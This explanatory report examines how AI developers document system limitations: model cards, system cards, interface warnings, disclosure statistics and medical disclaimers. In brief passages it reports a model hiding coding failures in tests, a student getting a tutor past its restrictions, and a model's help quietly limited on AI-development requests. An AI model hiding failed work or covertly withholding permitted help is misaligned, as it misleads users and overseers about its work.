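# Documenting the limitations of AI systems for users: disclosure methods and how they are enforced

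## What a limitation statement is and who reads it

A limitation of an AI system is a task, input or condition on which the system performs unreliably or can reasonably be expected to. A limitation statement is any text that describes one. Developers put these statements in manuals and technical documents, on the screen beside the system's output, in a chatbot's answers, and in the descriptions that other software loads before it calls the system. The statements are meant to prevent overreliance, which is accepting output that is wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

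A system in use usually has a provider, which builds or supplies it, and a separate deployer, which puts it to work, such as a bank that buys document-reading software. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "knowledge limits" for the boundary beyond which nobody should rely on a system's output. Researchers use "limitation" in a related sense. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings. For example, testing software on too little handwriting is a limitation of the study, and it tends to hide a limitation of the product, which is that it misreads handwriting.

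### Four kinds of limitation

A measured weakness is a condition on which someone has tested the system and found that it performs worse. For example, *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, a public service card from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers software that reads US driving licences and passports. It reports that on an internal set of licences from 50 states, the worst state had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of the document's fields that the software found. The card does not name the state, so a customer there cannot tell that the figure applies to them.

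An untested condition is one under which nobody has measured the system's performance, so the system may handle it well or badly. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a documentation template for industrial forecasting models, suggests that developers record rare events they have only simulated and parts of the operating range that their data do not cover.

Developers also rule out some uses, called out-of-scope uses, as distinct from the intended uses they designed and tested the system for. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of instruction files for AI systems that do research. The library's makers limit its healthcare-AI category to retrospective validation and exclude diagnosis and treatment of particular patients. Such an exclusion may rest on a failed test, legal caution or simply a wish to stay out of medicine.

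A general tendency can appear with any input. The usual example is hallucination, where a model presents false or invented content as fact. It can happen on any topic, and an invented sentence looks like a true one.

A reader's options depend on the kind of limitation. A user can work around a measured weakness. A deployer can test an untested condition to find out how often the system fails, and can either avoid a ruled-out use or bear the risk alone. A general tendency is the hardest to act on, because the only full remedy is to check everything, which removes much of the reason for using the system. Some wording leaves the kind of limitation unclear. "Not intended for handwriting" could mean that the developer tried handwriting and the system failed, or that the developer never tried it.

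### The readers and where they meet the statement

Developers who build applications on someone else's model read technical documentation. AWS's *Best Practices* page for Textract, the document-reading service that includes AnalyzeID, lists six supported languages, recommends images of at least 150 dots per inch and warns that merged table cells can give inconsistent results. Developers can act on each of these points before releasing the product.

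A purchaser may see much less. In a service description for UK public buyers, Amazon (2026) advertises that Textract reads handwriting and handles noisy or distorted text, but gives no accuracy figure for either. The "Service Constraints" section has two links, to usage quotas and a list of frequently asked questions. Quotas limit how much a customer can process and are unrelated to accuracy.

Purchasers who ask direct questions do somewhat better. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on four topics. Vendors did best on intended use and the limits of context, where 16 of the 39 earned top marks. But 21 reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a metric without giving a number.

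End users see limitation statements, if at all, on the screen while they are trying to do something else. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well people notice when an explanation of an AI system's output cannot answer the question at hand. For explanations that show how much each input counted towards one result, participants recognised about 29% of the unanswerable questions unaided and about 50% when the screen stated the explanation's scope. Adding guidance that supplied the missing information raised the figure to 66%.

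An AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and calls other software to complete a task, works from the text that people place in its input. *Scientific Agent Skills* describes a library that states several of the exclusions in its overview file. The agent loads a separate instruction file for each skill, so a limit recorded in the overview can be absent from the file the agent loads. The library's makers could confirm an explicit scope limit in only 10 of the 163 instruction files.

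Regulators read the documents that the law requires a provider to produce, and can compare them with the advertising and the system's behaviour. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires instructions for use, written for the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that duty into questions for makers of hiring software, including whether the instructions state limits on document layout, document length and video formats. The instructions are not written for the job applicant whose CV has the wrong layout. NIST, however, says that people affected by a system should have access to information about its limitations, as should end users, consumers and regulators.

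### A worked example: the form reader

In an invented example, a company sells software that turns scanned application forms into database records. It tests the software on 4,400 fields that clerks have already typed in correctly, and counts a field as right only if every character matches. The software gets 3,880 of 4,000 printed fields right (97%) and 312 of 400 handwritten fields right (78%). Overall, it gets 4,192 of 4,400 right, or about 95%. If the company published only the overall figure, it would be telling the truth but omitting the lower accuracy on handwriting, which is what a customer with handwritten forms most needs to know.

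The result also depends on the unit counted. Microsoft's documentation for text recognition describes a measure based on wrong words. An eight-word address with one wrong word counts as a failed field in the invented test, but as seven correct words out of eight when words are counted.

Both percentages come from samples, and another batch of forms would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: over many repeated samples, intervals built this way should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, gives the textbook formula. If p is the share of fields read correctly and n the number of fields, then

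margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Printed fields: 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 4,000) = 0.005, or about ±0.5 points.

Handwritten fields: 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 0.041, or about ±4 points.

The true rates are therefore probably between 96.5% and 97.5% for print and between 74% and 82% for handwriting. These ranges are too far apart for the gap to be explained by which forms happened to be chosen.

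The formula breaks down when samples are small and scores high. Suppose the company had tested 20 handwritten fields and the software had read all of them correctly. The margin would come out as zero, as if 20 fields had proved perfection. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of calculation below a few hundred test items and gives the Wilson interval as an alternative. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

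(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%. For 312 out of 400, it gives 73.7% to 81.8%, so the choice of formula hardly matters there.

The fields on one form are filled in by the same person, and a system that misreads one line of someone's handwriting will probably misread the next. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + ρ(B − 1)), where B is the number of fields per form and ρ measures how similar the results on one form are. With ten handwritten fields per form and a ρ of 0.1, the margin grows from 4 points to 5.6, and the 400 fields provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

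The company now has to tell its customers. It could write:

> May be less accurate on handwriting.

Or it could write:

> In our test, the software correctly read 78% of handwritten fields (400 fields, 95% interval 74–82%) and 97% of printed fields. We expect more than one handwritten field in five to contain an error, including in names and account numbers. A person should compare every handwritten field with the scan before saving the record.

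A usable statement has four parts: the condition, the measured rate, the consequence and what the user should do. The short warning has only the condition. Without the rate, a clerk cannot tell whether to check one form in a hundred or all of them. If errors fell independently, about seven in ten forms with five handwritten fields would contain at least one. Medical researchers follow a similar routine for their own studies, which Smith and colleagues adapted for machine learning. Researchers state where the limitation arises, what its impact may be, what alternatives existed and what they did to reduce the harm. A clerk has little use for the design alternatives but needs the rate and the instruction.

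Even the long version holds only for forms like those in the test. AWS illustrates this with two imaginary AnalyzeID customers, a security desk with a document scanner and a recruiter whose applicants hold their licences up to a webcam. The software will probably make different numbers of errors for the two, so AWS recommends in the card that customers test it on their own material.

### Why developers may say too little

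Economic theory predicts that sellers will reveal even facts that reduce their sales, provided buyers can verify quality and disclosure is free. The best seller publishes its results, and buyers then think worse of everyone who stays silent. The next best publishes to escape that suspicion, and so on until only the worst stays silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process often stops partway in real markets, because sellers pick the flattering facts and delay or bury the others.

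They also built a small market to study the result. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Some systems were poor because they had learned from bad data, but a third of the poor ones had a high accuracy score. If six systems in ten are poor, a high score raises the chance that a system is good from 40% to 67%. If nine in ten are poor, it raises it only from 10% to 25%. The score still improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But the maker of a poor system with a high score would gladly publish that score and withhold the quality of the data.

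Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues further reasons for disclosing little. They feared that competitors would get their answers through public-records laws, and some saw the FactSheet mainly as a chance to be noticed. Others had built on another company's model and could not describe details they had never been shown. However, one vendor said that sharing more had brought better opportunities with governments. People can be reticent even when they have nothing to sell. Machine-learning researchers told Smith and colleagues of a stigma around admitting limitations in papers.

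Vague warnings are easy to write. "May make mistakes" requires no testing, puts off few customers and can never be proved false. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found intended uses in almost all the model cards it examined (a model card is a structured document about one model), but limitations or inappropriate uses in fewer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reason to disclose selectively, and argues that this gets harder when the model card, usage policy and licence all have to agree. That seems only partly right, because a developer can leave the same limitation out of all three documents. The outside audits that the paper also proposes would do more to prevent selective disclosure.

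Even a willing developer would struggle to test every use of a general-purpose model. Anglin calculates that measuring the accuracy of a system that is right about 80% of the time takes 245 test items for a margin of error of five percentage points, and 983 for half that margin. A system that reads forms may have a dozen conditions worth testing. A chatbot with a thousand uses would need about 245,000 items with known answers for the five-point margin, and would need retesting whenever the model changed. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that documenting knowledge limits matters even more for these models because they have so many potential uses. But having so many uses also makes it likely that most will stay untested, and that users will get a sentence about a general tendency instead of test results.

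### Telling a user and building the limit in

The form company can also program the software to hold back every handwritten field until a clerk confirms it. This is an enforced constraint, a limit that software applies whether or not anyone has read about it. AWS recommends something similar to developers who use Textract, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each result. Where errors matter, AWS advises that the application discard results below a minimum score or send them to a person. The suggested minimum may be as low as 50% for archiving handwritten notes, and 90% or more for financial decisions.

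An instruction to stop is not yet a constraint of this kind, because it works only if the agent follows it. The clinical reporting file in *Scientific Agent Skills*, for example, includes an instruction to halt when source support or qualified review is missing. A threshold in code applies whether or not the agent follows instructions, but it can still miss errors. If the software misreads a digit and attaches a score of 95, the error passes a minimum of 90. Raising the minimum catches more errors but also sends more correct fields to the clerks, and the company cannot choose a sensible value until it has measured how often the software fails on handwriting.

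## Model cards, system cards and other documents

In a model card, developers describe what they built an AI model for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, basing it on nutrition labels for food and datasheets for electronic components. In the same year, Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, based on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers an AI service, which may contain several models. The GovAI Coalition also calls its questionnaire for vendors a FactSheet.

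Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, made the model card routine. The card is the README file in a model's folder, which the site displays as the model's front page. If the developer doesn't write one, visitors see a blank page. Most large studies of model cards use Hugging Face because it holds hundreds of thousands of them in one public place.

### Where limitations go in a model card

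In the 2019 model card format, developers record the uses they rule out under "intended use". The "factors" section lists conditions that might change performance, such as groups of people, equipment or lighting, and "quantitative analyses" gives a separate result for each. The last section, "caveats and recommendations", covers anything not included elsewhere, such as conditions that nobody has tested.

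The separate results are the most valuable part for a user, since an overall score can hide a weakness such as the form reader's trouble with handwriting. Developers often leave them out. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the evaluation sections of model cards tend to give one score for a whole test set.

Hugging Face's template puts most of this under one heading, "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", which developers can leave empty. Users told Hugging Face that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

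### System cards and service notes

A system card describes a model as its developer released it, including the safeguards and the safety tests. The difference from a model card matters when a company sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biologist could not learn from a card about the underlying model alone which requests Fable will refuse.

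Vendors also write service notes for paying customers, such as AWS's card for AnalyzeID or guides to calling a model from other software. These cover the product the customer uses and how to get results from it. They tend to be more practical than system cards, which address whether the company should have released the model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has headings for performance, coding, cybersecurity, science, safety, data privacy and availability, but none for limitations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also has no heading for limitations. Users who want to know what these models do badly will probably need another document.

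For Fable 5.2, the most useful document may be a page of advice for programmers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* opens with a list of symptoms, each with a link to a remedy. The model may end its turn before the work is done, or repeat existing code instead of merging it. It may also take too long on easy requests, in which case Anthropic recommends adjusting the effort setting. The company also warns about instructions that customers wrote for earlier models. Anthropic presents all of these as tips, but they are limitation statements. Unlike most warnings, they name both the problem and the remedy. However, the list doesn't show how often each problem occurs. It is also in the developer documentation, where someone using Claude to draft a letter has no reason to look.

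The Fable 5.2 system card has different priorities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who reviews each new card, goes through its chapters in order. The card covers biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents, and includes an assessment of the model's own welfare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, divides its space similarly. The chapter on hallucinations, whose one subsection covers performance in cases that users had flagged, starts on page 19, and the next chapter starts on page 20. Health takes up about two pages. The chapter on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) runs to 23 pages, and the chapter on monitorability (how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning) runs to 28. Page counts are a crude measure, and parts of the alignment chapter bear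 directly on everyday reliability, such as the sections on deception in coding tasks and on what the model does when its search tool is broken, but a customer would have to know to look for them there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November as a set of linked web pages with a PDF version. Its contents list covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and threat modelling, and one page is titled "Blocker Deception". The order suits a safety researcher, but a customer deciding whether to let the model work freely on a company's software would have to guess which pages are relevant.

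Customers may well learn of a model's limitations second-hand. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack, a technology news site, that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. As Owen points out, the headline does not give the comparison. A doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and a programmer would want to check the work much more closely in the second case. Owen advises running the tests and reading the changes before accepting them, which is sound at either rate.

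### How many cards describe limitations

In a snapshot of Hugging Face from 1 October 2022, Liang and colleagues found that 32,111 of 74,970 models, or about 43%, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect each standard section and found that developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. The site has grown so much since then that these figures are now useful mainly as a baseline.

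Two papers from the 2025 AI ethics conference AIES use data from mid-2024. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched 461,181 model cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 14% of the cards (64,116), compared with 17% in the 2022 snapshot.

The share of cards with risk information has fallen much further than the small decline in the headline figures suggests, because most of the risk sections contained none. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's request for details unchanged. Others only referred the reader to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, listed an actual risk. In the 2022 snapshot, by contrast, Rao and colleagues found only 367 sections without risk information.

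Automation is the likely cause. Hugging Face introduced new templates and a card-writing tool in December 2022, between the two snapshots. Some model-training software also creates cards automatically, with placeholders such as "More information needed". Checking whether a card has a limitations section, the old measure, became much less informative once a program could add the heading.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found almost the same number with a different method. They started from 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024, with or without a card, and removed placeholder text before counting. Developers had documented risks or limitations for 2.2% of the models, or about 10,000, and evaluation for 15.9%.

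The most recent count, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, is much higher. A team led from Seoul National University examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety.

| Study | Date of data | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
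|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | A section on risks or limitations | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | The same cards | At least one actual risk | 2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 ready-to-use models | Risk text, without placeholders | 2.2% |
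| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

The last row does not show that documentation improved between 2024 and 2026, because it covers only the 500 most popular models on the site, while the earlier studies included hundreds of thousands of hobby projects and variants. Popular models already had better cards in 2022, when 39% of the top 100 had a limitations section. The top 500 better represent what someone who only uses well-known models will find.

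Within the top 500 models, the number of downloads no longer made much difference, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards contained about governance and safety. The developer's identity was a better predictor. Cards for Meta and Google models used many safety-related terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. The researchers counted these terms from a list based on NIST's categories. The counts show which subjects a card mentions, but a card can mention bias often without reporting any results for it. The researchers also criticize many safety sections for consisting of broad disclaimers, without saying what the developer tested or which failures it saw.

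All of these studies leave out models that companies offer only as a paid service. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, fills part of the gap by scoring companies on what they disclose. The first edition covered ten developers and included indicators for whether a company describes its model's limitations, demonstrates them and lets outsiders evaluate them. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) reports that developers that published their models' weights consistently disclosed more than those that kept them private. Information on bias and safety was often missing, and companies often cited competition or the danger of full disclosure as the reason. Because the index rewards disclosure, a company can score well even if few of its users read what it publishes.

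### What developers write

The limitations that developers do describe range from very precise to useless. Liang and colleagues quote a warning on a summarising model's card that the model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of a text. A user can act on this by splitting longer texts. Rao and colleagues found cards that name particular dialects, a type of image distortion and a single emotion, fear, that a classifier handles badly. They also found useless descriptions, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

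Popular models are more likely to come with disclaimers. Liang and colleagues found that statements such as "not intended for production" appeared in 11.6% of completed limitations sections overall, but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models. Developers of popular models have more to lose if something goes wrong, and a disclaimer protects them even when it tells the user little. Warnings against specific uses were rarer, with only 8.1% of completed "uses" sections describing a misapplication.

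Rao and colleagues also compared what developers warn about with what has gone wrong. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and sort them into seven categories, then did the same with 869 incidents from a public database of AI failures. In a sample of 50 risks, GPT-4o's categories agreed with human reviewers' 84% of the time.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
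|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and lack of capability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers' two main concerns account for about half of the incidents, so they are worrying about real problems. The largest gap is in malicious use. Part of it may arise because the database draws on news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a classifier that is wrong one time in five. The same bias probably explains why overreliance is so rare among the incidents, since newspapers can't report a clerk accepting a wrong answer if nobody notices. The 0.6% is harder to excuse, because preventing overreliance is the main reason for telling users about limitations.

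### Better scores, fewer warnings

One might expect developers who test their models carefully to be more open about the weaknesses they find. Chakraborti and colleagues checked this on 7,092 models whose developers had also released the training data and other details. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a project changes the odds that its card documents risks. If p is the probability that it does, the equation has the form

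log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.913 × E + other terms

where E is 1 if the developer reported an evaluation and 0 if not. The other terms allow for the model's size, age, popularity, field of use and so on. Since e^0.913 is about 2.5, reporting an evaluation goes with odds 2.5 times as high. A model that would otherwise have had a 5% chance of carrying a risk section would have about a 12% chance.

This could be because testing reveals weaknesses that developers then write down, or because conscientious people fill in more sections of a form. Reporting carbon emissions, which reveals nothing about a model's errors, predicted risk documentation even more strongly. Risks were documented no more often for medical, legal and financial models, whose errors can do serious harm, than for other models.

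By contrast, among 789 of these models that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, developers were less likely to document risks for models with higher scores. The leaderboard ranked language models by their average score on six tests of subjects such as school science, common sense and arithmetic. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between models, was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. That would reduce an average chance of 8.7% to about 4%.

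Competition is a plausible reason, since a developer seeking a high ranking has little to gain from describing a model's weaknesses and may take a high score as proof that there are few. But only about 69 of the 789 models documented any risks, and the regression has 24 explanatory variables, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. I would not base a policy on the 53% figure, but the direction of the effect should worry anyone who picks a model from the top of a leaderboard.

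### Copied, outdated and missing cards

Of the 64,116 risk sections that Rao and colleagues found, 96% were exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates are unfilled templates, but developers also copy real text when they adapt someone else's model. Copying is reasonable up to a point, because an adapted model often inherits the original's weaknesses. But it may also gain new ones or lose old ones, and an error rate measured on the original may no longer hold. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* describes the opposite problem, in which safety information that still applies gets lost as people modify a model and republish it.

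Cards also go out of date. In a preliminary analysis of the edit history of Hugging Face models up to September 2023, Schölzel found that developers rarely updated a card after first completing it. A weakness that users discover a month after release is therefore unlikely to be added to the card.

The large companies revise their system cards, sometimes within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable", along with the effort setting at which Fable had done best on one test. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who read the card only in its first six days missed this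 important caution. Both companies list their changes at the front, which helps returning readers, but most people have no reason to read a system card twice.

Some developers publish model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until April. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. On Hugging Face, about 40% of the models in the July 2024 snapshot had no card. A delay of a few weeks does the most harm right after release, when users know least about the model's weaknesses.

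A model's documentation can omit a forbidden use even when the developer has published it elsewhere. Many developers list forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, but only 106 of the 500 popular models in the January 2026 study had one that counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without restricting how people use the software. A developer who downloads one may never learn that Alibaba objects to a use the licence appears to allow.

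### What a card about a model leaves out

Even a complete and current model card covers only the model, not the rest of the product that people use. A deployer adds its own instructions, documents, search tools and interface, and any of these can cause failures that the model's developer never saw. For example, a model may summarise well in the developer's tests but badly in a product that gives it the wrong files. The developer cannot document such failures, and the deployer may wrongly assume that the card already covers them.

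A product's risks also depend on how people use it. Rao and colleagues found a card for a text-to-video model that listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. The incident database includes a scam in which criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The risk and the harm are clearly related, but the card's wording would not help a bank or a video platform prevent such a scam. Rao and colleagues propose that every risk statement should at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur. That would make the statements longer, and developers would still have to guess at situations that only deployers know well.

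*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* proposes that developers fill in a standard safety card instead. The card would record which other models had influenced the model, for example by generating its training data, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Knowing these influences would help a deployer trace a weakness inherited from another model. However, the template makes benchmark results optional, and a deployer choosing between two models needs measured error rates at least as much as a record of influences.

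### Whether cards help readers

There is some evidence that a structured card works better than ordinary prose. In earlier work by Bogucka and colleagues, people who read cards setting out an AI system's purpose, risks and benefits found information faster and did better on tasks than people who read a narrative report (reviewed in Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*).

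A structured form can also help people write more complete disclosures. Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academics to describe how they had used AI in their research, with and without a form that took them through a series of questions. With the form, their statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the criteria for completeness. The study did not cover the limitations of models, and its participants had agreed to take part and answered the questions. Developers uploading models to Hugging Face can ignore the template, and tens of thousands of templates there are blank.

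The most direct test of model cards is an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes. They added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone. The effect of the cards is the difference between the two changes:

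effect = (change with new cards) − (change without)

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the model cards had no visible effect there. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads.

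Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a limitation statement, because a useful warning can reduce them. For example, a company with handwritten forms may decide against a model after reading on its card that it fails on handwriting. Schölzel's finding that models gain about 20 more "likes" when their cards have a risk section has the same weakness, and Schölzel acknowledges that popular models may attract better documentation. Neither study measured whether readers understood a model's limits or made fewer mistakes with it.

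Sceptics of disclosure point to nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often fail to inform their intended readers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* responds that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is fair for a company's engineers, but less obviously true of Hugging Face as a whole, where individuals contributed nearly 88% of the ready-to-use models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted. It does not apply to people who use a chatbot at work.

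People who never read a card can still benefit from it. In the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. The writer Jonathon Ready noticed the passage and warned that users would never know if Claude stopped helping them. Willison (2026), a widely read software blogger, passed this on the day after the card came out. A day later, Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that the passage described the "initial version" of these safeguards. Few customers would have found the passage themselves, but Ready could find it because Anthropic had published the card.

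## Warnings in the interface and in the model's answers

A warning on the screen can reach people who will never open a model card. An interface warning is text that appears where someone uses the system, such as the notice under the text box that a chatbot can make mistakes. A model can also write a caveat into its answer. Either kind helps only if it changes what readers do next. Researchers have tested these warnings on more than 4,000 people, with results ranging from a clear benefit to none.

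### Five forms of warning

| Form | What triggers it | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent line under the chat box | Nothing, since it is always there | The company that runs the interface |
| A notice at sign-up | A new account or first session | The same company |
| A banner on a sensitive topic | Software that detects the topic, such as medicine or self-harm | The same company, which writes the text in advance |
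| An accuracy figure beside the output | Each result, or a click for details | Whoever ran the test and chose the measure |
| A caveat in the answer | The model's response to the question | Nobody word for word, though the provider shapes it through training and the deployer through instructions |

A warning permanently displayed in the interface is the easiest kind to add and the least informative, because it looks the same beside right and wrong answers. If a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, the bank writes the warning. Companies mostly choose their own wording unless a regulator intervenes, as Italy's has done.

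A sign-up notice has room for more detail, but users see it only once, before they have run into a problem. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested similar notices on university students about to use an AI tutor. Some students had to spend at least 20 seconds on a page about the tutor's goals and restrictions, or on one that showed its full instructions. Both pages raised students' expectations of how helpful the tutor would be. After using it, these students lowered their ratings more than students who had read an unrelated text. A notice about what a system is for can evidently promote the system. The restrictions also tempted some students to break them, and one reported getting the tutor to write code it was supposed to refuse.

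A company can prepare the wording of a topic banner carefully, perhaps with a doctor's help, but the banner appears only if software detects the topic. Software that looks for the word "overdose" will miss a question about taking two tablets too many. An accuracy figure is more informative, but it has all the weaknesses of the test that produced it, as the form reader's overall score did.

Caveats in the answer are the hardest to control. For the classroom trial, Bo and colleagues told the model to "end each response with a disclaimer mentioning your limitations as a language model", and the tutor produced a slightly different reminder each time. A deployer could as easily tell a model to leave caveats out. Some caveats describe the model in general ("I am not a doctor") and work much like the permanent line. Others express doubt about one answer ("I'm not sure, but"), which can show a reader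 what to check if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### How often models warn about medical advice

In 2022, chatbots answering questions about mental health usually added that they were not professionals. By early 2025 they had almost stopped doing so. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from common internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times and looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The average share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

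The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly reflects one subject, mental health. The model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health, but its average for the other four subjects was about 13%, and for drug safety and interactions it was only 0.3%. Disclaimers were therefore already rare on some of the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm. The 2025 figure covers four models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%.

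Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and report a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems inconsistent with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers on chest X-rays and about 26% of its answers on the other images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, so disclaimers on images seem to have halved, and nearly all of those that remained came from Gemini.

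Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Similarly, developers of higher-scoring models on Hugging Face documented fewer risks. A model's high average accuracy does not help a patient whose mammogram it misreads, even if better models arguably need fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the disclaimers disappeared, because the companies do not publish how they train models to include or omit them.

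In the earlier study, the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, since it does not describe a limit of the model. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2025 with 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. The models advised the patient to consult a professional in 97% of the 908 answers. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, told patients to see a doctor, plainly or urgently, in 89% of its answers.

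The two results are compatible, but the studies differed in their questions as well as in how they counted answers. Reis and colleagues chose patients who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them. They recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so an answer that both disclaimed expertise and recommended seeing a doctor counted as a recommendation. GPT-4o rated the answers, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

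For a patient, "see your doctor" is probably more useful than "I am an AI", because it is an instruction. But the patient may read it as part of the medical advice and not as a warning that the rest of the answer could be wrong. Patients also learn little from it when nearly everyone receives it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly gave the same plain recommendation to see a doctor whether patients could safely have waited at home or needed an ordinary appointment. But they made urgent referrals much more often in emergencies.

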